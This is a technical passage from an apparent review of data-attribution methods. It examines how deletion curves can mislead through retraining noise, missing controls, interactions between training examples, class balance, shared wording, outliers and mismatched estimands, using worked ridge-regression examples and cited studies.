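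Regression to the mean adds to this. Cases selected because a noisy measurement was extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again. This training run probably got some of the 40 comments wrong by chance, when most runs would classify them correctly. Suppose a new model has a 75% chance of getting each of 16 comments right and always gets the other 24 wrong. Retraining on the same data would then fix 12 of the 40 on average, or 30%.

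The same bias can work in the other direction. If a study tests only examples that the original model classified correctly, the model will have gotten some of them right by chance, and their probabilities will tend to fall after any retraining. A proponent curve would then look better than it should. Requiring a correct answer from several seeds, as Bae and colleagues did, reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. A cleaner solution is to select the test examples with one set of runs and measure the baseline with another. The main 2022 curves are less exposed to this problem because their test examples were sampled at random within each class.

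### Controls for a removal test

The 2022 deletion tables contain no random-removal baseline. Such a baseline would show the effect of removing any *k* examples, including the effect of a smaller dataset and fewer training steps. If each run removed a new random set, it would also show how much a curve can vary by chance. Removing 100 random comments out of 50,000 would probably have had almost no effect on BERT-small, so the baseline is unlikely to undermine TracIn-WE's result. It would be more useful for the last-layer methods, some of which had results so close to zero that one can't say whether they beat chance. They may not have, given that attribution did no better than random removal in a later test on a Llama language model.

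A stricter control draws the random examples from the same labels as the deleted ones. Most of the top proponents of a toxic comment are themselves toxic, and removing them makes toxic comments rarer in the training set, which may make the model less likely to call any comment toxic. If a tenth of the 50,000 comments were toxic, removing 100 of them would remove 2% of the toxic comments. For a model whose predictions follow the class proportions, this lowers the logit by only about 0.02. Matching the labels matters more when more examples are removed. Tsai and colleagues removed up to 1,200 of 12,000 examples, which could be a fifth of one class, and the same calculation gives a shift of 0.22.

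A no-removal control measures the baseline itself. It should have at least as many runs as each point on the curve, and ideally the same seeds, because a full-data run and a deletion run with the same seed tend to err in the same direction. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the variance of the average difference over *R* pairs is

2σ²(1 − r) / R

At a correlation of 0.8, pairing needs a fifth as many runs as independent seeds to reach the same precision. To keep this correlation high in its test of single removals, *LoRIF* matched the initial weights and batches, and also turned off dropout and used only deterministic GPU operations.

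Pairing runs by seed can't remove all the noise. It cancels any shift in the output that is the same with and without the deleted examples, but the seed may also change how much those examples matter. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard used the same initial weights and data order within each comparison, and their leave-one-out effects still differed almost completely from one seed to another. A study therefore needs many closely matched pairs. *LoRIF* used 50.

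Finally, the error bars should reflect the choice of test examples. *LoRIF* resampled its 487 test passages 10,000 times and obtained 95% intervals of 0.353 to 0.377 for one method's rank correlation and 0.385 to 0.408 for the other's. These intervals omit the variation between seeds that the 2022 bootstrap covers, because they keep the 50 seeds fixed, as well as the 50 removed sequences. Resampling test examples and seeds together would cover both sources of variation. To compare two methods, one should resample their difference on each test example, which cancels the variation common to both.

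Most of these controls require little computation. Random sets depend on neither the test comment nor the attribution method, so the same retrained models can be used for all 40 comments and every method. With ten values of *k* and ten seeds, the toxicity experiment would have needed 100 runs for random removal, 200 for random removal within each of the two labels, and 10 with nothing removed. These 310 runs would take about 50 to 100 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the original experiment's 48,000 runs. A few extra seeds would be worthwhile because each of these models affects the baseline for all 40 comments.

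## When training examples act together

A weak deletion curve doesn't prove that a method's scores are wrong, even with the noise averaged out and the right baselines in place. Attribution methods score training examples one at a time, but the curve measures the effect of removing them as a set. The curve can be weak even when each score is accurate, because the joint effect of removing several examples may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

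*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains that if a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects, the most influential set of *k* examples is the *k* with the highest scores, so one ranking works for every *k*. This rule ignores interactions between examples, which can be large, as a very small regression shows.

### Four copies of one example

Ridge regression fits a linear model while penalising large weights. Suppose the model has a single weight *w* and predicts *w* times the input. The training set holds *m* identical examples with input 1 and label 1, and the penalty has strength 1. Training then minimises

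m(w − 1)² + w²

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so m(w − 1) + w = 0 and w = m/(m + 1). The prediction for a test example with input 1 is also m/(m + 1), which is 0.80 with four copies.

| Copies removed | Prediction | Actual change | Sum of single effects | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
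| 4 | 0.00 | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.16 |

Removing the first copy lowers the prediction by only 0.05 because the other three still pull the weight towards 1. Removing the last copy lowers it by 0.50, although the copies are identical.

The influence-function column follows from the formula. Halve the objective to get rid of a factor of two. Each copy then has a gradient of w − 1 = −0.2 at the trained weight. The curvature of the objective is 5, because the four copies and the penalty contribute 1 each. Removing *c* copies also removes their curvature, so the exact change is

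−0.2c / (5 − c)

An influence function keeps the original curvature, so it divides by 5 whatever the value of *c*. For four copies, it therefore underestimates the actual change by 0.64, of which 0.04 comes from errors in the individual scores and 0.60 from adding the scores together.

Adding copies one at a time to an empty training set raises the prediction by 0.50, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.05. Multiplying the first copy's effect by four would greatly overestimate the effect of adding all four, just as multiplying the effect of one removal by four underestimates the effect of removing all four. Summed scores can therefore overestimate the value of near-duplicates when selecting data and underestimate it when deleting data.

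### Neighbours that hide each other

Redundancy can completely hide the influence of training examples when they are removed one at a time. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a test example the label of the most similar training example. Suppose the three training comments closest to a test comment are identical copies labelled "toxic", and the next closest is labelled "non-toxic". Removing any single comment leaves at least two copies, so the prediction is still "toxic" and every leave-one-out effect is zero. Removing all three copies changes the prediction to "non-toxic".

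A method that estimated every leave-one-out effect perfectly would score every training comment zero, so its top three would be arbitrary. A text search would find the three copies. A method can therefore be wrong about the effects of single removals and still produce a better deletion curve than one that estimates them correctly. If the toxicity data contain many near-copies, that could partly explain why the TF-IDF control did so well there.

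Statisticians call this problem masking. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one outlier hiding the impact of another. Masking would rarely be as complete in a neural network as it is in the nearest-neighbour classifier, but the ridge example shows that partial masking can occur under ordinary conditions.

### Predicted and actual group effects

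In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how much these interactions matter on real data. They added up influence-function scores for groups of training examples and compared the sums with the results of retraining. They used logistic regression on five datasets, including spam emails and handwritten digits. For most datasets they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. To make the test difficult, they chose most groups so that the members were likely to act together, for example because they had similar features or all had high scores for the same test example.

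The sums ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects. The predicted sizes were often far off and usually too small, as in the ridge example. The exception was groups of opponents, whose removal lowered the loss on a test example.

This agreement is encouraging because a deletion curve depends on rankings. Some of it may reflect group size, since the largest groups were a hundred times as big as the smallest and removing more data usually has a larger effect. But size can't explain all of it. When Koh and colleagues grouped the MNLI sentence pairs by the crowdworker who wrote them, the number of pairs in a group did not predict the group's influence, yet predicted and actual effects still had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86.

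They also showed that agreement can be poor. In a synthetic dataset of 120 points, they picked pairs of points and a test example for which the influence functions' predictions had almost no correlation with a more accurate approximation of the removal effects, and some predictions had the wrong sign. They left open whether the good results on real data would extend to neural networks.

Later results suggest that they extend only partly. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) retrained models from scratch after removing groups of very similar examples. They tested six combinations of data and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. The rank correlation between summed influence scores and actual effects was high on handwritten digits but close to zero on the harder combinations. Summed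 TracIn scores did about as well as summed influence functions, so the problem isn't specific to one formula.

They then added a term for each pair of examples in the group. Let *u* be the shift in the parameters that an influence function predicts for an example, up to a constant, and *H_f* the matrix of second derivatives of the measured output. The term for examples *a* and *b* is proportional to

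κ(a, b) = u(a)ᵀ H_f u(b)

In logistic regression, this is usually positive for two similar examples with the same label, which are redundant, and negative for two similar examples with different labels. Including these terms raised the rank correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67, which is good evidence that interactions caused much of the error. The correction is incomplete, however. It would change nothing in the ridge example, where the prediction is a linear function of the weight and *H_f* is therefore zero. The error there arises because removing the copies also removes their curvature.

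This missing curvature probably matters more for large models. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) found that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removals, even in logistic regression, when a model has about as many parameters as training examples or more. A rescaled version predicted the effects considerably better with little extra computation.

A sum of scores can also be misleading when it is close to zero. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, point out that the members may all have weak effects, or may have strong effects that cancel. They found that the estimate for a group tended to be less accurate when the members' scores varied more, although they measured accuracy against a local approximation of retraining, not retraining itself. Scores can easily cancel in a group defined by its source, such as all the comments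 that one person labelled, but not in a list of top proponents, where all the scores are positive.

### When the top k is the best set to remove

Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Most Influential Subset Selection*, 2024) studied how to find the set of at most *k* training examples whose removal changes an output the most. They proved their main results for linear regression, where one can calculate the effect of any removal exactly, so they could ask whether choosing the *k* examples with the largest individual effects works even when those effects are known exactly.

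Whether the top *k* examples are the best set to delete depends on cross-leverage, which measures how much one training example's label affects the model's prediction for another. If cross-leverage is zero for every pair, the effects of deleting examples add up and the top *k* is the best set. If even one pair has nonzero cross-leverage, the top *k* can be the wrong choice.

One reason is amplification, where a group has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' effects. Hu and colleagues show that for *c* identical copies, the effect of removing all of them divided by the effect of removing one is

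c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

where *h* is the leverage, or how much an example's label affects the model's prediction for that same example. In the ridge example, *h* is 0.2 and *c* is 4, so the ratio is 16, which matches the changes of −0.80 and −0.05.

This can mislead a ranking, as adding four more training examples to the ridge example shows. Each new example has a label of 0.12 and an input of 1 on a feature that no other training example has. The test example has an input of 1 on all five features. Removing any one of the new examples lowers the prediction by 0.06, and these effects add up exactly, so removing all four lowers it by 0.24. An exact leave-one-out ranking puts the new examples above the four copies, because removing any one copy lowers the prediction by only 0.05. But removing all four copies would lower it by 0.80.

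In this case, no ranking can be best for every *k*. The best single example to remove is one of the new ones, but the best pair is two of the copies, which together lower the prediction by 0.13 instead of 0.12.

The top *k* can also fail through cancellation, where removing a second example undoes part of the effect of removing the first. Take a ridge regression with two weights, a penalty of strength 1 and two training examples:

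- A has the features (0, 1) and the label 4.
- B has the features (1, 1) and the label 1.

For a test example with the features (1, 0), the prediction is −0.40. Removing A raises it by 0.73, and removing B raises it by 0.40, so both are opponents of a high prediction. But removing both raises it by only 0.40, because B's effect depends on A. Fitting A makes the second weight large, so the model's prediction for B is too high, and fitting B then pushes the first weight down. Without A, fitting B pushes the first weight up, which makes B a proponent.

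If the training set also contained an example with no effect, removing that example and A would have almost twice the effect of removing the top two opponents.

The top *k* can still be the best set when examples interact, as long as the interactions favour the examples that already rank highest. If the four copies in the larger ridge example had also had the largest single effects, they would have been at the top of the ranking. There is some evidence that the top of a ranking often contains similar examples. Heo, Yun and colleagues used summed influence scores to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuned model averaged 57.3 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 66.9 when they included the interaction terms, which penalise similar examples. On handwritten digits, small selections based on the summed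 scores contained examples from only a few of the ten classes.

A list of similar examples is a poor guide to what to add to a training set, but it may produce a good deletion curve, because removing the examples together prevents them from replacing each other. A good curve is therefore weak evidence that an attribution method would select good training data.

A deletion curve only compares the lists that different methods produce, so it can show that one list had more effect than another but not how close either came to the best possible set.

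### Scoring again after each removal

An obvious remedy is to remove the top example, retrain, compute new scores and repeat. In the example with A and B, B would score as a proponent once A was removed, so it would stay in the training set. Hu and colleagues prove that, in cases of cancellation like this one, rescoring finds the best set of up to two examples to remove if that set includes the example with the largest single effect.

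Rescoring doesn't solve amplification. In the larger ridge example, removing one of the new examples leaves the others' effects unchanged, so the next round would pick another new example. After four rounds, the prediction would have fallen by the same 0.24. The nearest-neighbour case is worse because all the scores start at zero, so nothing guides the first removal.

In practice, rescoring often works well. Hu and colleagues compared it with a single ranking on a regression task on concrete strength, a logistic regression task and a small neural network for handwritten digits. Rescoring found sets with a larger average effect for every *k* tested.

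In related work on linear regression, Huang and colleagues studied whether removing less than 1% of the data can reverse a study's conclusion. They cite a trial of microcredit in which dropping 15 of more than 16,500 households reversed the sign of the result and left it statistically significant. Of the methods they compared, only rescoring after each removal passed all their tests. This doesn't contradict the proofs of Hu and colleagues, who constructed their counterexamples, because Huang and colleagues looked at data arrangements that might occur naturally.

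Yeh and colleagues did not rescore. Rescoring after each of 100 removals would take 100 successive rounds of training for each test comment. Rescoring after every ten removals would need no additional fine-tuning, because the ten models the procedure already trains at each value of *k* could supply the new scores. However, the runs would have to happen in sequence. Rescoring would also change what the curve measures, from the quality of the list a method produces in a single run to how well the method guides a repeated search.

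### Many documents for one fact

Dozens of documents in a language model's training data may state the same fact in different words. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes a controlled test of how this affects attribution. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, on 50 invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, and each document had its own wording and examples. Because the facts appear nowhere else, it is clear which documents the model learned them from.

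The test measures recall, which is the share of a fact's *N* documents that a method ranks among its top *N*. A random ranking would score 0.02 for every *N* in the table. EK-FAC is an influence function with an efficient approximation of the Hessian. TRAK is a related method that first compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers.

| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
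| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Training passes over each document | 200 | 40 | 20 | 7 | 4 |

TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Much of TRAK's decline seems to come from compression, since the version that kept more numbers still found half the documents at *N* = 50. Fewer training passes may also have lowered recall. The experimenters kept total training steps at about 1,000, so a model with 50 documents per fact was trained on each document only four times. The table therefore shows the combined effect of more documents and fewer passes over each one.

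The gradients still contained the information needed to find the documents. The usual loss gives a very small gradient for any token that the model already predicts confidently, and averaging over a whole document dilutes the contribution of the few tokens that state the fact. When the experimenters used a loss without this shrinkage and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, EK-FAC's recall rose to about 1.00 for every *N*. Changing the loss also made removals more effective in a separate retraining test.

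Even if a method finds every document that teaches a fact, removing some of them may have little effect because the others teach the same fact. In this experiment, models with five documents per fact answered all the test questions correctly, and so did models with 50. Someone who deleted 45 of a fact's 50 documents might therefore see no change in the answers. But the answers could change, because the models with five documents per fact saw each document 40 times, and so saw each fact 200 times. After the deletion, the model would see the fact only 20 times unless it was also trained for more passes.

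The start of a deletion curve can be flat because the training data is redundant or because the attribution method missed the documents that matter. When the supporting documents are known, one can distinguish these causes by deleting those documents in random order and retraining. If the output hardly changes, redundancy can explain the flat curve. If the output changes a lot while the method's curve stays flat, the method has missed important documents.

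Nobody has such a list for ordinary datasets, but a steep curve still gives some information about redundancy. In the toxicity experiment, for example, removing TracIn-WE's top proponents had a clear effect, so for at least some of the test comments, the tens of thousands of comments left in the training set could not fully replace the ones removed.

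## Other explanations for a steep or flat curve

Even when training examples act independently, a deletion curve can be steep or flat for reasons that have little to do with how well a method traces influence. A ranking may mostly reflect the examples' labels, their wording or the size of the model's errors on them, and removing examples chosen in any of these ways can change a prediction. A curve can also be flat because the method accurately estimates something other than the effect of deleting examples and retraining.

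### Labels and class balance

Top proponents tend to share the test comment's label, so removing them makes that label rarer in the training data and can lower its predicted probability, whatever the removed comments contain. On toxicity, all of the TF-IDF control's proponents share the test comment's label, because its measure of word overlap is never negative and the sign of each score therefore depends only on whether the two labels match.

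Removing proponents makes the correct class less common in the training data, and removing opponents makes it relatively more common. Even a ranking based only on labels would therefore tend to give curves with the right signs.

The size of this effect depends on the size of the class. Suppose that the model's logit for a class follows the class's share of the training data exactly. Removing *k* of the class's *N* examples then changes the logit by

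ln(1 − k/N)

Yeh and colleagues do not report the class shares of their AG News sample. If the four topics have equal shares of the 50,000 items, *N* is 12,500, and removing 100 items from one topic lowers the logit by 0.008. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, reached at a probability of 0.5, so the probability falls by at most 0.002. Averaged over the ten values of *k*, the fall is at most 0.0011, less than 1% of TracIn-WE's AUC-DEL+ of −0.166.

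The effect may be larger on toxicity, where one class is probably much smaller. The paper doesn't give the share of toxic comments either, so the table shows, for a range of shares, how much the logit changes after removing 100 comments with the test comment's label.

| Toxic share of the 50,000 comments | Toxic test comment | Non-toxic test comment |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| 10% | −0.020 | −0.002 |
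| 20% | −0.010 | −0.003 |
| 50% | −0.004 | −0.004 |

Half of the 40 test comments were toxic. Even if only 5% of the training comments were, class balance would lower the average probability over the ten values of *k* by at most 0.003. That is 3% of TracIn-WE's effect, but more than a fifth of last-layer TracIn's AUC-DEL+ of −0.013. Class balance therefore can't explain the steep curves in the 2022 paper, though it could account for a noticeable part of the nearly flat ones.

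Class balance matters more when a study removes a large part of a class, and attribution rankings can be very uneven across classes. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* used several methods to choose which CIFAR-10 images to keep. A network reached 30.8% accuracy when trained on 500 random images, 23.2% on the top 500 under an EK-FAC influence function, and 15.7% on the top 500 under TRAK. Giving each class a fixed quota substantially improved all the standard attribution methods, so much of their poor performance came from class imbalance in their selections. Deleting the same images would also have removed more of some classes than others.

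As a control, Bae and colleagues removed random examples with the test example's label. Another control is to let every method choose only from training examples with that label, so that at each *k* all methods remove the same number of examples from the same class. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* did this for CIFAR-10, for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and for RTE, a textual-entailment dataset. The methods still differed, and class balance can't explain those differences. On RTE, for example, the EK-FAC influence function flipped the most predictions when few examples were removed, and the paper's own methods caught up at larger removals.

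The paper warns that restricting deletions to one class may also amplify their effect, presumably because each deletion then makes the correct class rarer. The restriction makes methods comparable, but it doesn't show how much of any one curve is due to class balance. To measure that, one can add the random same-label line to the plot, or delete random examples from the other classes to keep the proportions constant. The restriction also excludes proponents with a different label, such as the photographs of dogs that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish.

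### Shared wording

TracIn-WE compares only shared words and markers, so it may pick out training examples with the same vocabulary rather than related content. Yeh and colleagues addressed this with their no-overlap test on toxicity, in which they removed comments only from the 5,000 training comments with the least word overlap.

With ordinary fine-tuning, TracIn-WE had an AUC-DEL+ of 0.002 and an AUC-DEL- of −0.003, and last-layer TracIn had 0.001 and −0.013. All four values have the wrong sign. Yeh and colleagues repeated the test with the word embeddings frozen at their pretrained values and found weak effects with the right sign.

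| Method, with frozen embeddings | AUC-DEL+ | AUC-DEL- |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn-WE | −0.018 | 0.026 |
| TracIn-WE, start and end markers only | −0.008 | 0.015 |
| TracIn-WE without common tokens | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| TracIn, last layer | −0.006 | 0.010 |
| Influence functions, last layer | −0.009 | 0.008 |

Their explanation concerns pairs of words that start with the same embedding. If the embeddings can change, training on one word may move it away from the other, so what the model learns about the first need not apply to the second. If the embeddings are frozen, the two words remain identical to the model, so anything it learns about one applies to both. Freezing the embeddings also means that training has to change the later layers, which process every comment, so influence can pass more easily between comments that share no words.

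TracIn-WE's AUC-DEL+ of −0.018 has a standard deviation of 0.005, so it is unlikely to be retraining noise. Its lead over last-layer TracIn is only about two standard deviations. The effect disappears without the common tokens, which include the markers and other frequent words. Yeh and colleagues conclude that the gradients for these tokens carry some information about the rest of the text.

TracIn adds up how much each training step reduced the loss by moving the parameters. Frozen embeddings do not move, so by that definition every TracIn-WE score in this experiment should be zero. The scores still predicted some of the effects of removal, so they must have measured similarity between comments rather than what happened during training.

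We would also expect weak effects from a smaller pool. A random pool of 5,000 comments, a tenth of the data, would contain only about 10 of the original top 100 proponents. Repeating the test with such a pool would show how much of the drop comes from the missing word overlap. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that influence depends on shared words. It also provides no evidence that TracIn-WE finds comments with the same meaning in different words when the model is trained normally.

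A method that relies on shared words can produce a steep curve and still be correct, because the model may have learned an insult from the comments that contain it. However, the curve is not evidence that the method recognises similar ideas.

In larger language models, the form of an answer may matter as much as its vocabulary. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the answers to questions from five benchmarks in seven formats. The benchmarks covered subjects such as trivia, mathematics and code, and the formats fell into three groups: true/false or yes/no, a choice of four options, and JSON, a structured data format. They then measured the cosine similarity of the loss gradients, which compares the gradients' directions, not their lengths. They excluded the input and output embeddings so that shared answer words could not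 cause the similarity.

After correction for noise in individual gradients, gradient similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same group of formats, and about zero between versions of the same benchmark with different groups. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also appeared in the data selected by LESS, which uses gradient similarity to select fine-tuning data. For a multiple-choice exam benchmark, examples answered with a letter were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the candidate pool.

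Kim and colleagues measured gradients and did not remove any data, but their findings suggest that answer format could make a deletion curve misleading. The top proponents of a history question with four options might be multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Removing enough of them could make the model worse at answering with a letter, which would lower the probability of the right letter even if none of the removed questions were about history. Removing random examples with the same answer format would control for this. Format can also be a real benefit, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, since training data in a benchmark's format often improves scores on it.

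### Examples that top every list

Last-layer TracIn gave one training comment an extreme rank for 39 of 40 test comments, largely because it favours examples with large training errors. Yeh and colleagues cite *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020), which made a similar observation about influence functions and traced the problem to the length of the gradients.

The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The length of the test example's gradient is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends only on the length of the training example's gradient and the angle. That length is usually large when the model makes a large error on the training example. An outlier or a mislabelled example can therefore rank highest for many test examples, even if its gradient is only roughly aligned with each of theirs.

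Barshan and colleagues proposed dividing each influence score by the size of the shift in parameters that the training example causes:

I(z, z′) / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖

Unlike ordinary influence, the resulting score, called relative influence or RelatIF, measures how much each training example could change the loss on *z′* if the parameters may move only a small fixed distance. It is equivalent to the cosine of the angle between the test gradient and the parameter shift, so the length of the shift does not affect the score.

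One experiment used influence functions and relative influence to find the top five proponents of each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in a small convolutional network. Influence functions returned only 4,869 different training images, and the network gave the correct classes of these images an average probability of 0.51. Relative influence returned 26,381 different images, with an average probability of 0.91. Its lists were therefore much more specific to each test image and contained more typical examples.

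They also ran a small removal test on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, they removed the top proponent and retrained a logistic regression with the same random seed. The last column of the table gives the square root of the sum of the squared changes in loss across the whole training set.

| Removed example | Rise in loss on the test digit | Shift in parameters | Change in training losses |
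|---|---|---|---|
| Top by influence functions | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Top by relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The first two methods' effects on the test digits differed by only 0.0022, which is less than either method's standard error. But removing the example chosen by influence functions changed the rest of the model about ten times as much. A deletion curve measures only the effect on the test example, so the two methods would look about equally good, and the one that picks outliers could even look slightly better.

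However, high-loss examples don't always make a curve steep. Last-layer TracIn's curves were nearly flat even though its lists were full of high-loss examples. An example with a large gradient would change the parameters a lot in one training step, but removing it may make little difference to a model trained for 20 passes through 50,000 comments.

Checking for this problem requires no additional training. Each retrained model in the toxicity experiment lacked the top proponents or opponents of one test comment, but it could also have been tested on the other 39. If removing the proponents of one toxic comment lowers the probabilities of the other 19 toxic comments by the same amount, the effect is not specific to that comment. Testing every retrained model on all 40 comments would show this for each attribution method. It would also show whether a method's 40 lists are so alike that the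 experiment tests only a few different deletions.

Outliers may be a greater problem in language modelling than in classification. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) describes the problem as especially severe for language models because the gradient of a text sums over all its tokens. LESS uses cosine similarity so that long texts don't rank highly only because their gradients are large.

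Normalising the scores also discards information. For a model with a single output, the loss gradient is the training error multiplied by the gradient of the output. Dividing by the size of the parameter shift cancels the size of the error and leaves only its sign. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* uses this property to explain why relative influence picks fewer outliers. But an outlier may have had a large effect, and someone looking for labelling mistakes would want to see it. Barshan and colleagues suggest that people who work with unreliable data may want rankings both with and without normalisation.

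### Scoring one quantity and measuring another

Sometimes a method does poorly on a deletion curve because it answers a different question. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that an attribution score has no definite meaning until one specifies three things:

- **Behaviour:** the output of interest, such as the loss on a test example or the probability of its correct class.
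- **Intervention:** the change to the training data, such as removing an example or giving it extra weight.
- **Training process:** how the model responds to the change, for example through one gradient step or a complete retraining.

The deletion curves in the 2022 paper measure how the probability of the correct class changes when *k* examples are removed and the model is fine-tuned again from the pretrained weights. An influence function instead estimates the effect of a small change in one example's weight, and TracIn estimates an example's effect over the steps of the original run. The two methods can therefore rank examples differently even if each estimates its own quantity perfectly.

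To see how much these choices matter, Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST, a setting where they could calculate most of the effects exactly. They changed one component at a time and used Kendall's τ to compare the resulting rankings of 1,000 training images. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Component | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
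|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.00 |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Loss and raw score of the correct class | 0.41 |
| Intervention | Removal and a very small extra weight | 0.98 |
| Intervention | Removal and a larger extra weight | 0.77 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.96 |
| Training process | One gradient step and moving to the new optimum | 0.04 |

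The hard margin is the correct class's raw score minus the highest other score. The soft margin takes all the other classes into account, but it rises whenever the loss falls, so it gives the same ranking as the loss.

Agreement between the effects of removing an image and giving it extra weight fell to about zero in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. This may overstate the difference between the two interventions. They agree when they move the loss in opposite directions, which happened for only 5% to 11% of the images, while unrelated effects would agree about half the time. If the network had not fully converged, further optimisation could have moved the loss in the same direction under both interventions, which would look like disagreement.

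### Which mismatches affect the 2022 curves

TracIn scores come from the loss, while the deletion curve plots a probability, but this difference is mostly harmless. A classifier's loss is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct class, so the loss rises whenever *p* falls. Li and colleagues prove that two behaviours related in this way give the same exact ranking of training examples for a given test example.

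Averaging over seeds can break this agreement. Suppose that removing example A always leaves a probability of 0.50, while removing example B leaves 0.90 in half the runs and 0.20 in the other half. The average probability is lower without A (0.50 against 0.55), but the average loss is higher without B (0.86 against 0.69). Which example appears more influential therefore depends on whether one averages probability or loss.

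Representer points have a more serious mismatch because they explain the raw score of the correct class, which can rise while its probability falls if another class's score rises more. On Fashion-MNIST, rankings by raw score and by loss agreed only moderately. The mismatch could have put representer points at a disadvantage in the 2022 comparison, but it doesn't explain why last-layer TracIn, which uses the loss, did about as badly.

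For most methods, the largest mismatch is probably between the training process the formula assumes and the actual run. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) lists possible differences, including in the optimiser, batches, data order and learning-rate schedule. For example, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned with momentum, which carries part of each step into later ones, while the TracIn formula assumes plain gradient steps.

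Changing how long a network trains can reverse which attribution method is better. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions predicted the outputs of retrained models better than TracIn when the networks had trained almost to convergence. TracIn did better when they trained networks for only three epochs on data with deliberately corrupted targets. This reversal is expected because influence functions assume convergence.

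### Removing mislabelled images from CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues also tested whether the choice of behaviour matters when the goal is to clean a dataset. They mislabelled 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained the image network ResNet-18 on all 45,000. They used 5,000 other images with trusted labels to estimate which training images did the most harm, removed the worst 10% and retrained. The table shows the change in test accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three seeds. LiSSA is an influence function that approximates the inverse Hessian.

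| Behaviour used for the scores | TracIn | LiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | +1.06 ± 0.92 | +1.40 ± 0.79 |
| Raw score of the correct class (logit) | +3.20 ± 0.22 | +0.11 ± 0.67 |
| Hard margin | +2.23 ± 0.95 | +2.21 ± 0.96 |

Random removal lowered accuracy by 1.67 points. TracIn's advantage with the raw score probably came from finding more mislabelled images. These made up 83% of the images it removed using the raw score and 54% using the loss. With LiSSA, the raw score was the worst choice, so the best choice depends on the method.

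The results for smaller removals are less convincing. At 5%, TracIn gained nearly the same amount with the raw score (1.45 points) as with the loss (1.30). At 1%, every method lost accuracy. Li and colleagues blame noise among the few highest-scoring images, but random removal, which uses no scores, also lost 2.58 points at 1%, compared with 0.83 at 5%. Retraining noise seems more likely, especially since each figure comes from only three retrained networks.

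In language models, the choice of which part of the output to score also matters. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 had wrong answers and 500 had explanations copied from other questions. They used average precision to measure how well each ranking found one kind of error; a random ranking would score about 0.10. For wrong answers, scores based on the answer token reached 0.64 to 0.94, while those based on the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. Explanation scores were better at finding the copied explanations. The results of the paper's removal test on a backdoored model also depended on this choice.

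### Does the mismatch matter in practice?

If the maintainers of a comment filter plan to delete comments and retrain, they may not care why a method fails. A method that accurately estimates another quantity is still the wrong tool for them, and its flat curve counts against it. Yeh and colleagues chose the deletion test for a similar purpose, to find training examples whose removal or correction would fix particular mistakes. Li and colleagues recommend checking the selected examples with an actual intervention when feasible.

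This defence of the deletion curve is convincing when the planned use matches the test, but attribution has other uses. Someone whose message was blocked by the filter might ask which training comments led to the decision. The answer should include every comment that contributed, even a near-copy whose removal would change nothing, so a flat curve would not show that the answer was wrong.

A steep curve doesn't guarantee a useful ranking either. If removing random toxic comments lowers a toxic comment's probability just as much, the maintainers didn't need the attribution method. If the top proponents affect every prediction, deleting them may fix one mistake and cause others. However, overall accuracy hardly changed when Yeh and colleagues removed opponents to correct misclassified comments.

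## Removal tests on larger language models

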